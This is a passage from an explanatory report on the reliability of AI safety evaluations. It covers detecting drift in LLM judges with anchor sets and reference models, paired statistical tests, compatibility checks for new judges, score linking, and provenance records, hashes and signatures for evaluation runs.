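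The pipelines also aren't equally credible. *Inference for Reasoning Models* scored the same model on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1% because it looked for the answer letter in the first position of the reply, where the prompt format didn't reliably put it. Reporting a range of 21% to 77% would be misleading, since the lowest score comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring method.

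*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) found similar problems in social science. It re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only the specifications that fit a stated causal theory. One finding still looked fragile. In the second case, a notorious instability came from specifications that no stated theory supported. In the third, the re-analysis reversed the original verdict of fragility.

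Steegen and colleagues want analysts to include every plausible option, even those that seem less likely to be right. Analysts can still remove bad specifications, but somebody has to decide which options are plausible. A useful test is whether the company would be willing to publish a pipeline's result if that were its only result.

For the same reason, "15 of 24 pipelines" doesn't mean the claim has a 62.5% chance of being true. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display multiverse results, reports that researchers tend to reject conclusions based only on the collection of estimates and to focus on the specifications behind those estimates. It argues that current charts make this hard.

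Agreement between pipelines can't reveal an error they all share. If the harness had cut off every answer at the mistyped 50-token limit, all 24 pipelines would have produced a reassuringly low rate. Their results would also have agreed if the assistant had been trained on the test requests, or if all three judges had missed the same kind of scam.

Using several measuring tools helps with errors that come from one tool. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed a social-science study under 960 combinations of choices, including whether to label text with older statistical classifiers, fine-tuned models or large language models. But a new judge can't restore text that the harness cut off. Someone has to read the raw answers or rerun the test with a different harness to find that error.

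## Anchor sets and reference models for detecting drift

The company behind the assistant measured 1.1% in March and 0.6% in September, and wants to know whether its pipeline changed in between. It can find out by measuring something that stayed the same. If the pipeline now gives a different result for it, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the pipeline has drifted.

The company can detect drift by keeping an anchor set or a reference model fixed. An anchor set is a collection of stored answers with frozen human labels, which the judge rescores at intervals. Since the answers and labels stay the same, any shift in the scores comes from the judge. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar control set for leaderboards that depend on Perspective API. A reference model is an unchanged model that the company runs through the whole pipeline again, from the first request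 to the final percentage. The company should choose an open-weight model that it can run itself.

### What each control detects

The table shows how the two controls respond to changes between March and September.

| Change | Anchor scores | Reference model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the judge | Move | Moves |
| Someone rewrites the judge's instructions | Move | Moves |
| The harness cuts answers off earlier | Stay | Moves |
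| Editors drop or reword requests | Stay | Moves |
| The company loosens its safety classifier | Stay | Moves, if the run includes the classifier |
| The analysis script starts counting 3s as harmful | Stay, if the company compares raw scores | Moves |
| The company retrains the assistant | Stay | Stays |
| The assistant trains on the test requests | Stay | Stays |

Neither control responds to the last two changes, because both concern the assistant itself. Together, the two results narrow down the cause.

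| Anchor scores | Reference model's rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stays | The pipeline is probably the same, so a new rate for the assistant comes from the assistant or from chance |
| Stay | Moves | The harness, dataset, classifier or analysis changed |
| Move | Moves | The judge changed, perhaps along with something else |
| Move | Stays | The judge changed on kinds of answer that the reference model rarely gives, or two changes cancelled out |

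When both move, the company can separate the causes if it kept the reference model's March answers. Suppose the judge flagged 80 of the reference model's 1,000 answers in March and 110 in September. The company gives the March answers to the September judge, which flags 85. The change of judge therefore accounts for about five of the 30 extra flags, and the other 25 come from elsewhere in the pipeline.

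The reference model has to give harmful help with some of the requests, perhaps 10% to 50%, so that its score can move in either direction. A model that refuses everything would score 0% both in a sound pipeline and in one that cuts every answer off after 50 tokens.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to hold back a new software release if the old release also fails on the current infrastructure, because the comparison no longer has a fixed reference. The team should wait until it understands why the old release failed. By the same reasoning, a company should investigate an odd reference result even if its assistant's own result looks good.

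An unchanged total doesn't prove that the pipeline is unchanged, either. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) revised only the harness and kept the video model, its weights and the test videos fixed. Each of the 506 tests paired a physically possible video with an impossible one, and the model had to pick the possible one. They ran every test in four settings, so the model could pass a given test in all four, some or none.

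The first revision fixed a bug in how the harness averaged the model's scores. Accuracy moved from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 tests changed category, and eight of those switched between right in all four settings and wrong in all four. The second revision was a deliberate change of scoring method. Accuracy rose to 51.1%, even though 114 tests got worse and 100 got better. The number of tests the model mostly got right fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy still rose because the model got more tests right in two settings and wrong in the other two, and the calculation leaves those tests out.

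This is a small study of one model, and Huo and colleagues analysed both revisions after they had found the bug by reading the code. Still, their figures are a good reason to compare reference runs item by item.

### A paired test on 400 anchors

Suppose the company has 400 anchors. The judge agreed with the human labels on 376 of them in March (94%) and on 360 in September (90%).

| | Agrees in September | Disagrees in September |
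|---|---|---|
| Agreed in March | 354 | 22 |
| Disagreed in March | 6 | 18 |

An unpaired test would treat the two results as if they came from separate samples of 400 answers each. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / 400), or 1.92 percentage points. The observed difference of 4 points is about 2.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 and is borderline evidence of a change.

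An unpaired test allows for the possibility that the September sample contained harder answers, which can't be the case here because the answers were identical. The paired test uses only the 28 anchors whose result changed, since the other 372 give no evidence about whether agreement went up or down. If the judge is the same and merely varies from run to run, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 6, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.004, so the company can be fairly confident that the judge has changed.

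The statistician Quinn McNemar described this problem in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact version of his test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model have damaged it. In one case, a model lost 0.79 points of accuracy over several datasets after they stored some of its calculations less precisely. Treating the two scores as independent overstated the error and hid the loss, but comparing them item by item gave a p-value of about 0.00002. Kübler and colleagues test only for losses, but the company should test in both directions, since a judge that improves also changes the reported rate.

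The p-value depends on how many anchors changed as well as on the net loss. If the judge had lost agreement on 38 anchors and gained it on 22, agreement would still have fallen from 94% to 90%, but the p-value would be about 0.05. If it had lost 14 and gained 14, the test would detect no change in agreement, even though 28 verdicts had changed. To detect that kind of change, the company has to compare the number of changed verdicts with the number that change when it runs the same judge twice.

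The company also needs to know whether the judge has become worse at labeling harmful answers or harmless ones. Suppose half of the 400 anchors are harmful answers. If the whole net loss of 16 is among those, the judge's sensitivity has fallen by eight percentage points, and it would miss one or two more harmful answers in a test that contains 20. If the net loss is among the harmless anchors, the false positive rate has risen by eight points, which could add nearly 80 false alarms to a test of 1,000 requests. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because anchors tend to be harder to judge than everyday refusals, but the assistant would almost certainly exceed its 2% limit.

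### Separating a worse product from a changed judge

The paired test works well for comparing two dates, but some companies monitor live conversations continuously, using a judge to score them and an alarm that goes off when the scores fall. The scores could fall because the product got worse or because the judge got stricter, and the alarm doesn't distinguish between the two. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to determine which happened.

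In Li's set-up, a cheap judge scores every item and an expensive one scores a sample. The main monitor uses these scores to raise an alarm when quality drops. A second monitor uses a set of anchors to check the expensive judge for drift.

1. **The anchor gap.** At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one anchor drawn at random. All scores run from 0 to 1. If the judge gives y and the human label is h, the gap is g = (y − h + 1) / 2, so 0.5 means perfect agreement. The baseline q is the average gap for the original judge over all the anchors. A judge that was always more generous than humans causes no alarm, as long as it stays equally generous.

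2. **The betting process.** The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor, it multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(q − g), where λ is the size of the bet, chosen only from earlier results. A second bet, with the sign reversed, covers a more lenient judge. If the judge hasn't changed, the average gap is still q and the bets are fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If the judge has changed, the stake tends to grow.

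3. **The guard window.** If the main monitor raises an alarm, the system waits for W more items before blaming the product. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes first or within those W items, "system" if only the main alarm has come by then, and "none" if neither monitor raises an alarm.

With λ = 1 and a gap that is always 0.10 below the baseline, the stake grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors. Real gaps vary, so the stake goes up and down and usually takes longer to reach 100.

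The threshold of 100 comes from a theorem called Ville's inequality. In a fair game, the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. One of Li's datasets has five rating criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. Two bets on each make ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. The company can check the stakes after every anchor without increasing that risk.

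An ordinary z-test gives no such protection, because its 5% error rate applies to a single test planned in advance. Li describes the usual practice as repeating the test on a rolling window whenever a new score arrives, and found that this raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Each stream contained about 240 anchor scores, which gave many chances for a false alarm. For comparison, 27 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 75% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁷), although tests on overlapping windows aren't independent. The betting process raised false alarms on 3% of the same streams.

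### How well Li's method worked

Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. Each run had 1,200 items, with the change after item 300, and Li repeated it 60 times with different random draws.

In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. Whether the monitor detected the change depended on the number of anchors and how often the judge rescored an anchor.

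| Anchors | How often the judge rescores one | Detected on assistant answers | Detected on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The method never attributed the judge's drift to the product in this test. Li acknowledges that this is less impressive than it sounds, because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises scores. Detection was also slow. Even with 200 anchors, the median delay on assistant answers was 498 items.

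In a second, harder test, Li kept the same judge model but told it to grade more strictly, which lowered most scores and could set off the main alarm. The product also got worse in half of the 120 runs. The method gave the verdict "judge" in 110 runs with a guard window of 300 items, but in only 91 with a window of 50.

Li counts all 110 "judge" verdicts as correct, including 53 in which the product had also declined, reasoning that the main alarm can't be trusted once the judge has changed. But a company that took "judge" to mean that the product was fine would be wrong in those 53 cases. After a "judge" verdict, the company has to repair or replace the judge and then retest the product.

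Larger changes were easier to attribute. The strict instructions lowered scores more on summaries than on assistant answers, and the median delay was shorter for summaries (205 items) than for assistant answers (370). With the 300-item window, every run got the right verdict (Li's text gives 240 runs, twice the number in the results table).

With too few anchors, a monitoring method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product, which can be worse than missing the change. Li simulated a judge becoming stricter, using 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 items, and a 50-item window. The main monitor reacted long before the anchors did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A company that makes its main monitor more sensitive therefore also has to rescore anchors more often, or widen the window and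 wait longer for a result.

The set-up with 200 anchors costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that, the sampled items for 30 and the anchors for 20. With the 300-item window, the cost on assistant answers rises to between 68% and 71%. A version that costs 21% as much misses most real declines in the product.

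The 60 runs repeatedly sample one set of scored items, so "60 of 60" is a thorough measurement of only one change of judge. Li also used average quality ratings, which shift slightly with every item. A rate of harmful help near 1% gives the main monitor much less information.

### Testing a new judge before using it

If the company knows a replacement is coming, it can examine the new judge before using it to score anything important. Zhang and Yang propose a compatibility test of about 200 calls, in which the old and new judges score the same anchors. The test checks in turn for the three failures they identified (lost resolution, a new ranking and a uniform shift).

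| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half of the anchors get the same score, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD on average | Don't use it |
| Has the ranking changed? | The two judges' rankings agree less than either judge's rankings agree when it scores the anchors twice | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
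| Have the scores only shifted? | The judges put more than 10% of anchors on different sides of the pass mark | Convert the old scores, using the anchors |

The second question is answered using Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The repeat runs account for each judge's ordinary variation.

Zhang and Yang tried the test on a change of judge from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, with thresholds they had set before seeing any scores from this pair. Each judge scored 48 research proposals three times. The average score fell from 5.96 to 5.25, a shift of 0.45 SD. GPT-5.5 still separated sound proposals from flawed ones clearly, by 3.11 SD compared with 3.52 for GPT-5.4. The two judges' scores fell on opposite sides of the pass mark of 6 for 12.5% of the proposals. These results met the test's criteria for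 converting the scores.

The two judges then scored 220 other proposals as a check. The shift was larger there, at 0.73 SD, and the judges' scores fell on opposite sides of the pass mark for 33% of the proposals. Converting the old scores reduced that to 19%.

The trial used only the thresholds for the first and third questions. Judging by Zhang and Yang's figures, the second would have led to different advice. On single scores, the rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed at τ = 0.85, below the judges' agreement with themselves (0.89 and 0.92). Under the rule in the table, the company should therefore rescore everything, which would have been the better advice given the 19% that remained after conversion.

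The test doesn't need many anchors, but the company has to choose them deliberately. For the Qwen and Gemma judges, at least 94% of random subsets of 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set, provided each subset included both sound and flawed proposals. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors without that condition, 62% of the draws couldn't be used to answer the first question.

Both parts of the first threshold matter. The Mistral judge that gave 93% of proposals the same score would have failed the 0.30 SD rule in only about half of the resampled anchor sets. The rule about identical scores detects such a judge far more reliably.

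A safety team would have to change the thresholds. A sound judge gives most answers in an ordinary refusal test the lowest score, so the rule about identical scores would reject every good judge unless harmful and borderline answers were a large share of the anchors. A 10% disagreement about what counts as harmful is also very large compared with a 2% limit. Zhang and Yang settled on their thresholds after seeing most of their open-weight results, and present them as a proposal. The team could set its own by running its present judge several times and recording how much the results vary.

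### Linking scores from different tests

Anchors can also make results from two versions of a dataset comparable. In the earlier example, the company compared two assistants on the 950 requests that appeared in both versions of its test. Such comparisons become harder when a test grows for years and the newest models have answered few of the original items.

Schools and exam boards solve the problem with item response theory, a statistical model of how test-takers answer questions. Ai2's *fluid benchmarking* applies it to language models and describes each test item by two numbers. The difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

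P = e^(aθ + d) / (1 + e^(aθ + d))

Here θ is the model's ability, a is the item's discrimination, and d is higher for easier items.

Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test, where every item has a = 1 and d = 1. Model B scores 70% on a harder test, where every item has a = 1 and d = 0. Solving the formula for θ gives an ability of 0.39 for A and 0.85 for B. Model B is stronger despite its lower score, and we would expect it to score about 86% on the easy test.

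This works only if the values of d for both tests are on the same scale, which *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, ensures by using shared items.

1. A group of reference models answers the first dataset, and the researchers estimate a and d for each item.
2. They sort the items into clusters with similar values and keep one typical item from each cluster as an anchor.
3. When they add a dataset, they estimate a and d for the new items but hold the old anchors' values fixed. If they re-estimated everything, the scale would move and old values of θ would no longer be comparable.
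4. A new model answers only the anchors. The researchers estimate its θ and predict its score on the full tests.

In experiments with about 400 models, 100 anchors per dataset were enough to predict scores on the full dataset to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The errors were substantially larger when Habba and colleagues chose the items with the highest discrimination instead of a typical item from each cluster, because the high-discrimination items covered only a narrow part of the range.

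An error of 2 to 3 points is small for a capability test on which models score between 30% and 90%, but too large to support a claim of "fewer than 2%". The method also needs dozens of reference models; on one group of tests, results were unstable with 25, and about 100 were needed. Few companies could run that many models through a safety test, though the maintainers of a public benchmark could.

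Two tests with no items in common can still be linked if the same models are run on both. *A Psychometric Alternative to Static Benchmarks* (2025) calls this common-person linking, with models in place of people. It also found that ranking models by estimated ability instead of raw percentage moved 23% to 31% of them by more than ten places. A company that publishes a linked score should therefore label it as linked and give the raw percentage next to it.

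Similar methods can put two judges' scores on one scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to achieve most of the error reduction that this conversion can provide. It recommends repeating the conversion before combining scores from different judge versions.

### When anchors give the wrong answer

Anchors that differ from ordinary answers can make a change look larger or smaller than it is. The new Gemma judge was 0.30 SD stricter than the old one on Zhang and Yang's anchors but only 0.11 SD stricter on the wider pool of proposals. With GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the shift.

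The anchors also have to cover the whole range of scores. The old Gemma judge had given all of Zhang and Yang's anchors between 6 and 8 points. When they fitted a line to these anchors to convert old scores to new ones, it was far too steep, and its predictions for other proposals were less accurate than the unconverted scores. An anchor set for the assistant should contain plain refusals, clear cases of harmful help and many cases in between, such as the answer to request 417.

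The anchors that best detect a change are poorly suited to measuring error rates. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to change, because they cost money and add no information about whether something got worse. Borderline answers are more likely to change, but a judge's error rate on them will be much higher than in ordinary use. The company could keep one set of mostly borderline answers for detecting drift and a separate random sample of real answers for estimating the judge's errors.

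Saturation causes a similar problem. If the judge already agrees with the human labels on every anchor, the set can't show that a new judge is better, and the anchors may be too easy to reveal that a new judge is slightly worse. The company should add answers that are harder to grade when agreement gets close to 100%.

Leakage is a risk with any judge run by an outside provider, because the company sends the provider its anchors each time it checks the judge. If the provider trains on them, the next judge may do well on the anchors and worse on everything else. Judges sometimes recognise what they are grading. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the newer Qwen judge could identify 29% of the proposals by title and the older one 12%, although this doesn't prove that either had trained on them. The company should never send the human labels along with the answers. It can also hold back half of the anchors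 and use them only once a year. If the judge has improved only on the half used regularly, the company should suspect a leak.

Human labels can also go out of date. The company might decide in June that scam messages "for staff training" count as harmful. A judge that applies the new rule would disagree with the March label for request 417, and the anchor monitor would report drift even though the judge is right. Li recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically. The company should then recalculate the baseline with the new labels, preferably while it still has the same judge. Someone also has to decide when an anchor no longer resembles real use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a test set built from costly past failures can gradually end up testing only a narrow historical workflow, and advises giving the set a named owner and rules for retiring items.

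Rare harms are the hardest to cover. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a monitor with only 20 essays caught four out of five version changes, but each essay had a detailed score and some versions differed by as much as 13% of the scale. A yes-or-no verdict on a harmful answer gives much less information than a detailed score. A random sample of 400 of the assistant's answers would contain about four harmful ones, so the company has to collect harmful answers deliberately, for example from older versions of the assistant or from the reference model.

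Even then, there will be few anchors for each type of harm. Suppose the company has ten anchors about poisons, and the old judge flagged all ten but the new one flags five. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.06. At least six verdicts have to change, all in the same direction, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If the judge's sensitivity to one type of harm drops by ten percentage points, a set of 60 such anchors has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the drop, and the company would need about 90 for a 90% chance. For the most serious types of harm, it may be cheaper to have people read every answer than to build an anchor set large enough to check the judge.

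## Provenance records for evaluation runs

To compare its September pipeline with its March pipeline, the company has to know exactly how it ran the March test. A script that identifies the judge model only as "latest" doesn't show which version it used. The company needs a provenance record, a stored account of the components, versions and settings that produced a result.

### A record for the March test

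An auditor who wasn't there should be able to learn from the record what the company tested, what it used, who ran the test and when, and how the percentage was calculated from the answers. The table gives an invented record for the 1.1%. A commit identifies one saved version of a program's code. The hashes are shortened.

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company test? | Assistant | Snapshot assistant-2026-03-02, hash 7be1…c09d |
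| | Safety classifier | Version 4, on, blocks above a score of 0.5 |
| What did it use? | Dataset | Version 1, 1,000 requests, hash e3a8…51f2 |
| | Harness | Commit 4e7a91c, with standing instructions, hash 90bb…7d16 |
| | Assistant's settings | Temperature 1, limit of 500 tokens, one answer per request |
| | Judge | Requested as "latest"; the provider's replies named judge-2026-02-10 |
| | Judge's instructions | Full text, hash 02d4…b8e7; temperature 0 |
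| Who ran it? | People responsible | Evaluation team; a reviewer from another team |
| When? | Start and finish | 12 March 2026, 09:04 to 11:37 UTC |
| How did the answers become a score? | Raw outputs | 1,000 answers with classifier scores and judge replies, hash c5f0…2a39 |
| | Answers that reached the limit | 21 |
| | Retries | Four, all after server errors |
| | Exclusions | None |
| | Unreadable judge replies | Three, counted as harmless |
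| | Analysis | Scores of 4 and 5 count as harmful; script at commit b21d0f8 |
| | Result | 11 of 1,000, or 1.1% (95% interval 0.55% to 1.96%) |

This record lists the judge under two names because the company requested an alias and the provider's replies included the name of the version that answered. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for evaluation results whose software uses replies similarly. When it converts a log that requested "gpt-4o-mini", it can replace that name with "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" if the model's replies contain the longer one. In September, the replies to the company would have included a different judge's name, so the company would have known that the judge had changed before announcing that it had nearly halved its rate. The record still relies on the provider to report the version correctly.

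Recording how many answers reached the limit would have exposed the mistyped 50-token limit, because nearly every answer would have stopped at exactly 50 tokens. In an extreme case from *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a model scored 0.08% on a set of mathematics problems with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The book recommends reporting the limit, the lengths of the answers, the share that reached the limit, and the conditions that make the model stop.

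The record also gives the number of unreadable judge replies and the rule for counting them, so an outsider can work out that the worst case is 14 harmful answers instead of 11.

### Drawing the test in W3C PROV

A flat list of components doesn't show which step each one affected. The company has to run the assistant again if the classifier had the wrong threshold, but only has to recount the stored scores if the analysis script had a bug.

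PROV, a general vocabulary for describing where data came from, makes these links explicit. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published it in 2013. Its core terms are entity, activity and agent. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a dataset file, one version of a judge, or the figure of 1.1%. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity or an entity.

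The March test has three activities, which match H, J and A in the formula R = A(J(H(M, D))). The names of the activities are in capitals here, and everything else is an entity.

```
assistant snapshot ----+
safety classifier -----+
dataset version 1 -----+--> RUN TEST --> 1,000 answers --+
harness and settings --+                                 |

|
judge version ---------+                                 |
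judge's instructions --+--> GRADE <----------------------+
                              |
                              v
                         1,000 replies --+

|
analysis script -------------------------+--> ANALYSE --> 1.1%
```

The evaluation team is the agent for all three activities and acts on behalf of the company. The judge's provider is a second agent for the grading. PROV also allows a program such as the judge to be an agent, but treating the judge as an entity is better here because the company wants to record the judge's version and eventually replace it.

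PROV has a standard name for each link. For example, the grading "used" the judge, and the link from the replies back to the grading is "wasGeneratedBy". PROV's arrows point from a result to its causes, the opposite direction from those in the drawing, so a program can start at the 1.1% and follow the arrows back to every component.

Because an entity's features are fixed, a changed component has to be recorded as a new entity. When the editors drop 50 requests, the company records version 2 of the dataset as a revision of version 1, and the March result stays linked to version 1. One of PROV's consistency rules is that no activity can use an entity before it exists, so a program can reject a record in which the analysis script read the judge's replies before the judge produced them.

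PROV doesn't specify what to record about a judge model. A valid PROV record could describe it only as "a language model", so the company still needs a list of fields to record for each component.

### Judges and safety classifiers in existing formats

Several formats already provide such lists. Every Eval Ever has one file for each run and an optional second file for the individual test items. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues draw on those files and show readers what is missing. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software for tests in which a judge compares two models' answers. The software automatically records every run. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, also writes a log for every test (UK AISI, *Log Files*).

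| Format | Judge model | Judge's instructions | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Optional | Required if the record describes a judge | No field of its own |
| Evaluation Cards | Shown if the run data includes it | Shown if the run data includes them | Not part of the reproducibility check |
| JudgeArena | Always recorded | Hash always recorded | No field |
| Inspect | Depends on how the test's author set up the scoring | Depends on how the test's author set up the scoring | No field of its own |

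None of the four has dedicated fields for the safety classifier, probably because their designers were mostly thinking of tests of bare models. Every Eval Ever and Inspect both have free-form fields where the company could describe its classifier. But another company would probably choose different names for the same details, so no program could reliably compare the two records. A proper set of fields would record the classifier's version, threshold and harm policy, whether it was on during the test, and what happens to a request it blocks.

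*Inference for Reasoning Models* focuses on the layer below the judge. It recommends reporting every result with the exact model file, the prompt and scoring method, the decoding settings, the numerical precision, the hardware, and the name and version of the inference engine (the software that runs the model). These details also matter for safety tests. The book cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the engine moved the success rate of jailbreaks by 8.9 percentage points.

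The Every Eval Ever format requires a record's creation date, but the test date is optional. Contributors often don't have the test date, according to comments in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a July 2026 collection of feedback on the format. For a hosted judge, the test date can be the best clue to which version of the judge was used, as it was for Perspective API.

JudgeArena's records include counts of wins, losses, ties and missing verdicts, which help readers work out how a win rate was calculated. In Lushtaku and colleagues' example, a model won 3 of 30 comparisons, lost 23 and tied 2, and the other 2 had no verdict. The reported win rate is 0.143, which matches 4 out of 28, so the software must have counted each tie as half a win and left out the missing verdicts. If the model had won both of the missing comparisons, its win rate would have been 0.20.

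JudgeArena's record would also miss some changes that matter in a safety test. It contains a hash of the test items' index numbers, which confirms that two runs used the same selection of items. But if an editor reworded request 417 and kept its number, the hash wouldn't change. The record also lists the output files and their sizes, but changing a 3 to a 4 in the file of verdicts would leave its size the same. The company should therefore hash the full text of the requests and every output file.

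### Individual answers and later corrections

Item-level records can reveal faults that don't show in a total score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, the Stanford benchmark, and compared each item's score with the officially released one. On one test, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the official run and the rerun used the same HELM recipe but selected entirely different examples, because the order of the rows had changed somewhere in the data processing.

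The first of these faults could make a model look safer in a refusal test. Batzner and colleagues note that their record format can expose a discrepancy but may not explain it when nobody recorded how the model was running.

Inspect stores the input, output, target and score of every item. Its viewer also shows the dataset, the scoring details and the code's commit, according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*. By default, the log keeps the raw messages exchanged with the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for failed calls. A company that wants to know later whether the provider's filter altered an answer should switch on full logging before the test. For most large providers, Inspect also saves the identifier of each request, so the company can ask the provider about a particular call. It doesn't save these identifiers when it sends requests in batches.

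Sometimes a score needs correcting. If a human reader decides that the answer to request 417 deserves a 4, Inspect can store the new score with the editor's name and reason, keep the old score in a history, and recompute the total. Every Eval Ever doesn't allow changes to an accepted record, so a contributor has to add a correction or a retraction. Inspect's method is more convenient, but it keeps the history in the same file as the score, so anyone who can edit the file can delete the history. The company should therefore keep an untouched copy of the original log.

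### How complete published records are

By May 2026, Every Eval Ever contained more than 200,000 results, and Batzner and colleagues counted how often each field had an entry. Every result had an entry for the model, but in 98% of results the service or platform that ran it was missing or listed as "unknown". About 71% of the results came from the research website alphaXiv, so the 98% figure may mostly reflect that site's recording practices. When Batzner and colleagues gave equal weight to each of the 31 source formats, the platform appeared in 27% of results, and the temperature and the answer limit in 23% each.

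Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked a basic setting. They also compared 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both a developer and an outside party had published a result. The outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers had filled in 0.0%. In tests of AI agents, every result lacked the test plan and the limits on time, messages or tokens.

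Research papers have similar gaps. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 papers whose experiments ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the inference engine in the text.

These figures describe only what is public, and a developer may hold much better records internally. Some blanks may also exist because programs copied a paper's table of results but missed settings in its appendix. The headline figures don't cover judges or safety classifiers, so they don't show how often published safety results identify either one.

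Making more fields compulsory wouldn't necessarily help. Batzner and colleagues kept the required list short because a strict format would have excluded most existing results. Even a required field may contain no useful information. The harness's name and version are required, but the July feedback includes a proposal to tell contributors to enter "unknown" when they don't have them, and the reviewers hadn't settled whether "unknown" should be allowed everywhere. A record should at least distinguish between "we didn't write this down", "this doesn't apply" and "we are withholding this", so that an auditor knows which missing details can still be requested.

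The most reliable solution is for the harness to fill in the record automatically, as Inspect and JudgeArena do. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms filled in by hand duplicate work and have rarely caught on. The company could also program its harness to stop before the first request if the classifier's version is missing.

### What a matching hash shows

In October, an auditor asks the company for the file of 1,000 answers from March. The auditor computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the March record. If the hashes match, the file is almost certainly identical to the original, because nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same hash under a standard method such as SHA-256.

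The match is only useful if the company couldn't have changed the record too. So the company should have given the auditor a hash of the whole record in March, or published that hash somewhere with a reliable date. One hash is enough because the record contains the hashes of all the other files.

A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but the file may still be flawed. For example, it may contain answers that were cut off after 50 tokens. A different hash can also result from a trivial change, such as sorting the same 1,000 requests in another order. JudgeArena avoids this problem for its index numbers by computing a hash that doesn't depend on their order.

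The company can hash the instructions it sent to the hosted judge and the replies it received, but not the judge's weights, which stay on the provider's servers. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that no record can make a hosted closed model fully reproducible. The company still needs the permutation test described earlier to find out whether the judge has changed.

### What a signature shows

To sign a record, the company processes it with a secret key that only it holds. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact record. If someone later changes the 1.1% to 0.9%, the check fails.

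The signature doesn't show that the record is true. The company could sign a record with a false date or a missing exclusion, or run several tests and sign only the best one. Suppose the assistant's true rate is exactly 2%, so the claim of "fewer than 2%" is false. One test with 1,000 fresh requests has about a 47% chance of giving a rate below 2%. If the company runs five such tests, the chance that at least one does so is about 96%, and the signature on that test's record would be valid.

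An outside body could make this harder by issuing a number before each test and expecting a signed record for every number. If the company started a test and never reported it, the outside body would see a number with no record. The company could still run practice tests without asking for a number, unless the outside body also controls the test questions.

Signatures are more useful for dividing responsibility. The judge's provider could sign a statement of which model version answered, the company could sign the test record, and an auditor could sign the recount. If the judge later turns out to have been a different model, the auditor can see who made the false statement. That gives each party a reason to check its statement before signing.

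### Keeping parts of the record private

The company can't publish the whole record. The 11 harmful answers include working scam messages, and transcripts from a test about biological weapons could be far more dangerous. Publishing the requests would let other developers train on them. The classifier's exact threshold may help attackers, and the standing instructions may be a trade secret.

Sharing an ordinary log file can easily release all this by accident, since an Inspect log contains the requests and answers as well as the settings. A log can also be risky for the person who receives it, because Inspect's retry function runs code named in the log. UK AISI advises people to retry only logs they trust.

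The company can split the record into a public part and a part for auditors.

| Item | Public | Auditors only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Number in each category, and a hash | Full text |
| Answers | Number with each score | Full text, on a computer the company controls |
| Judge | Version, instructions and settings | Raw replies |
| Safety classifier | Version, and whether it was on | Threshold and harm policy |
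| Analysis | Script and exclusions | Reasons that would reveal a request |

Publishing the number of answers with each score is safe and useful. If the company reports that 11 answers got a 4 or 5 and seven got a 3, anyone can work out that the rate would be 1.8% if the threshold were lowered to 3.

If the company publishes a plain hash of a secret detail such as the threshold, an attacker can hash 0.01, 0.02 and so on until one matches. To prevent this, the company should add a long random string, called a salt, to the value before hashing it, and reveal the salt only to the auditor.

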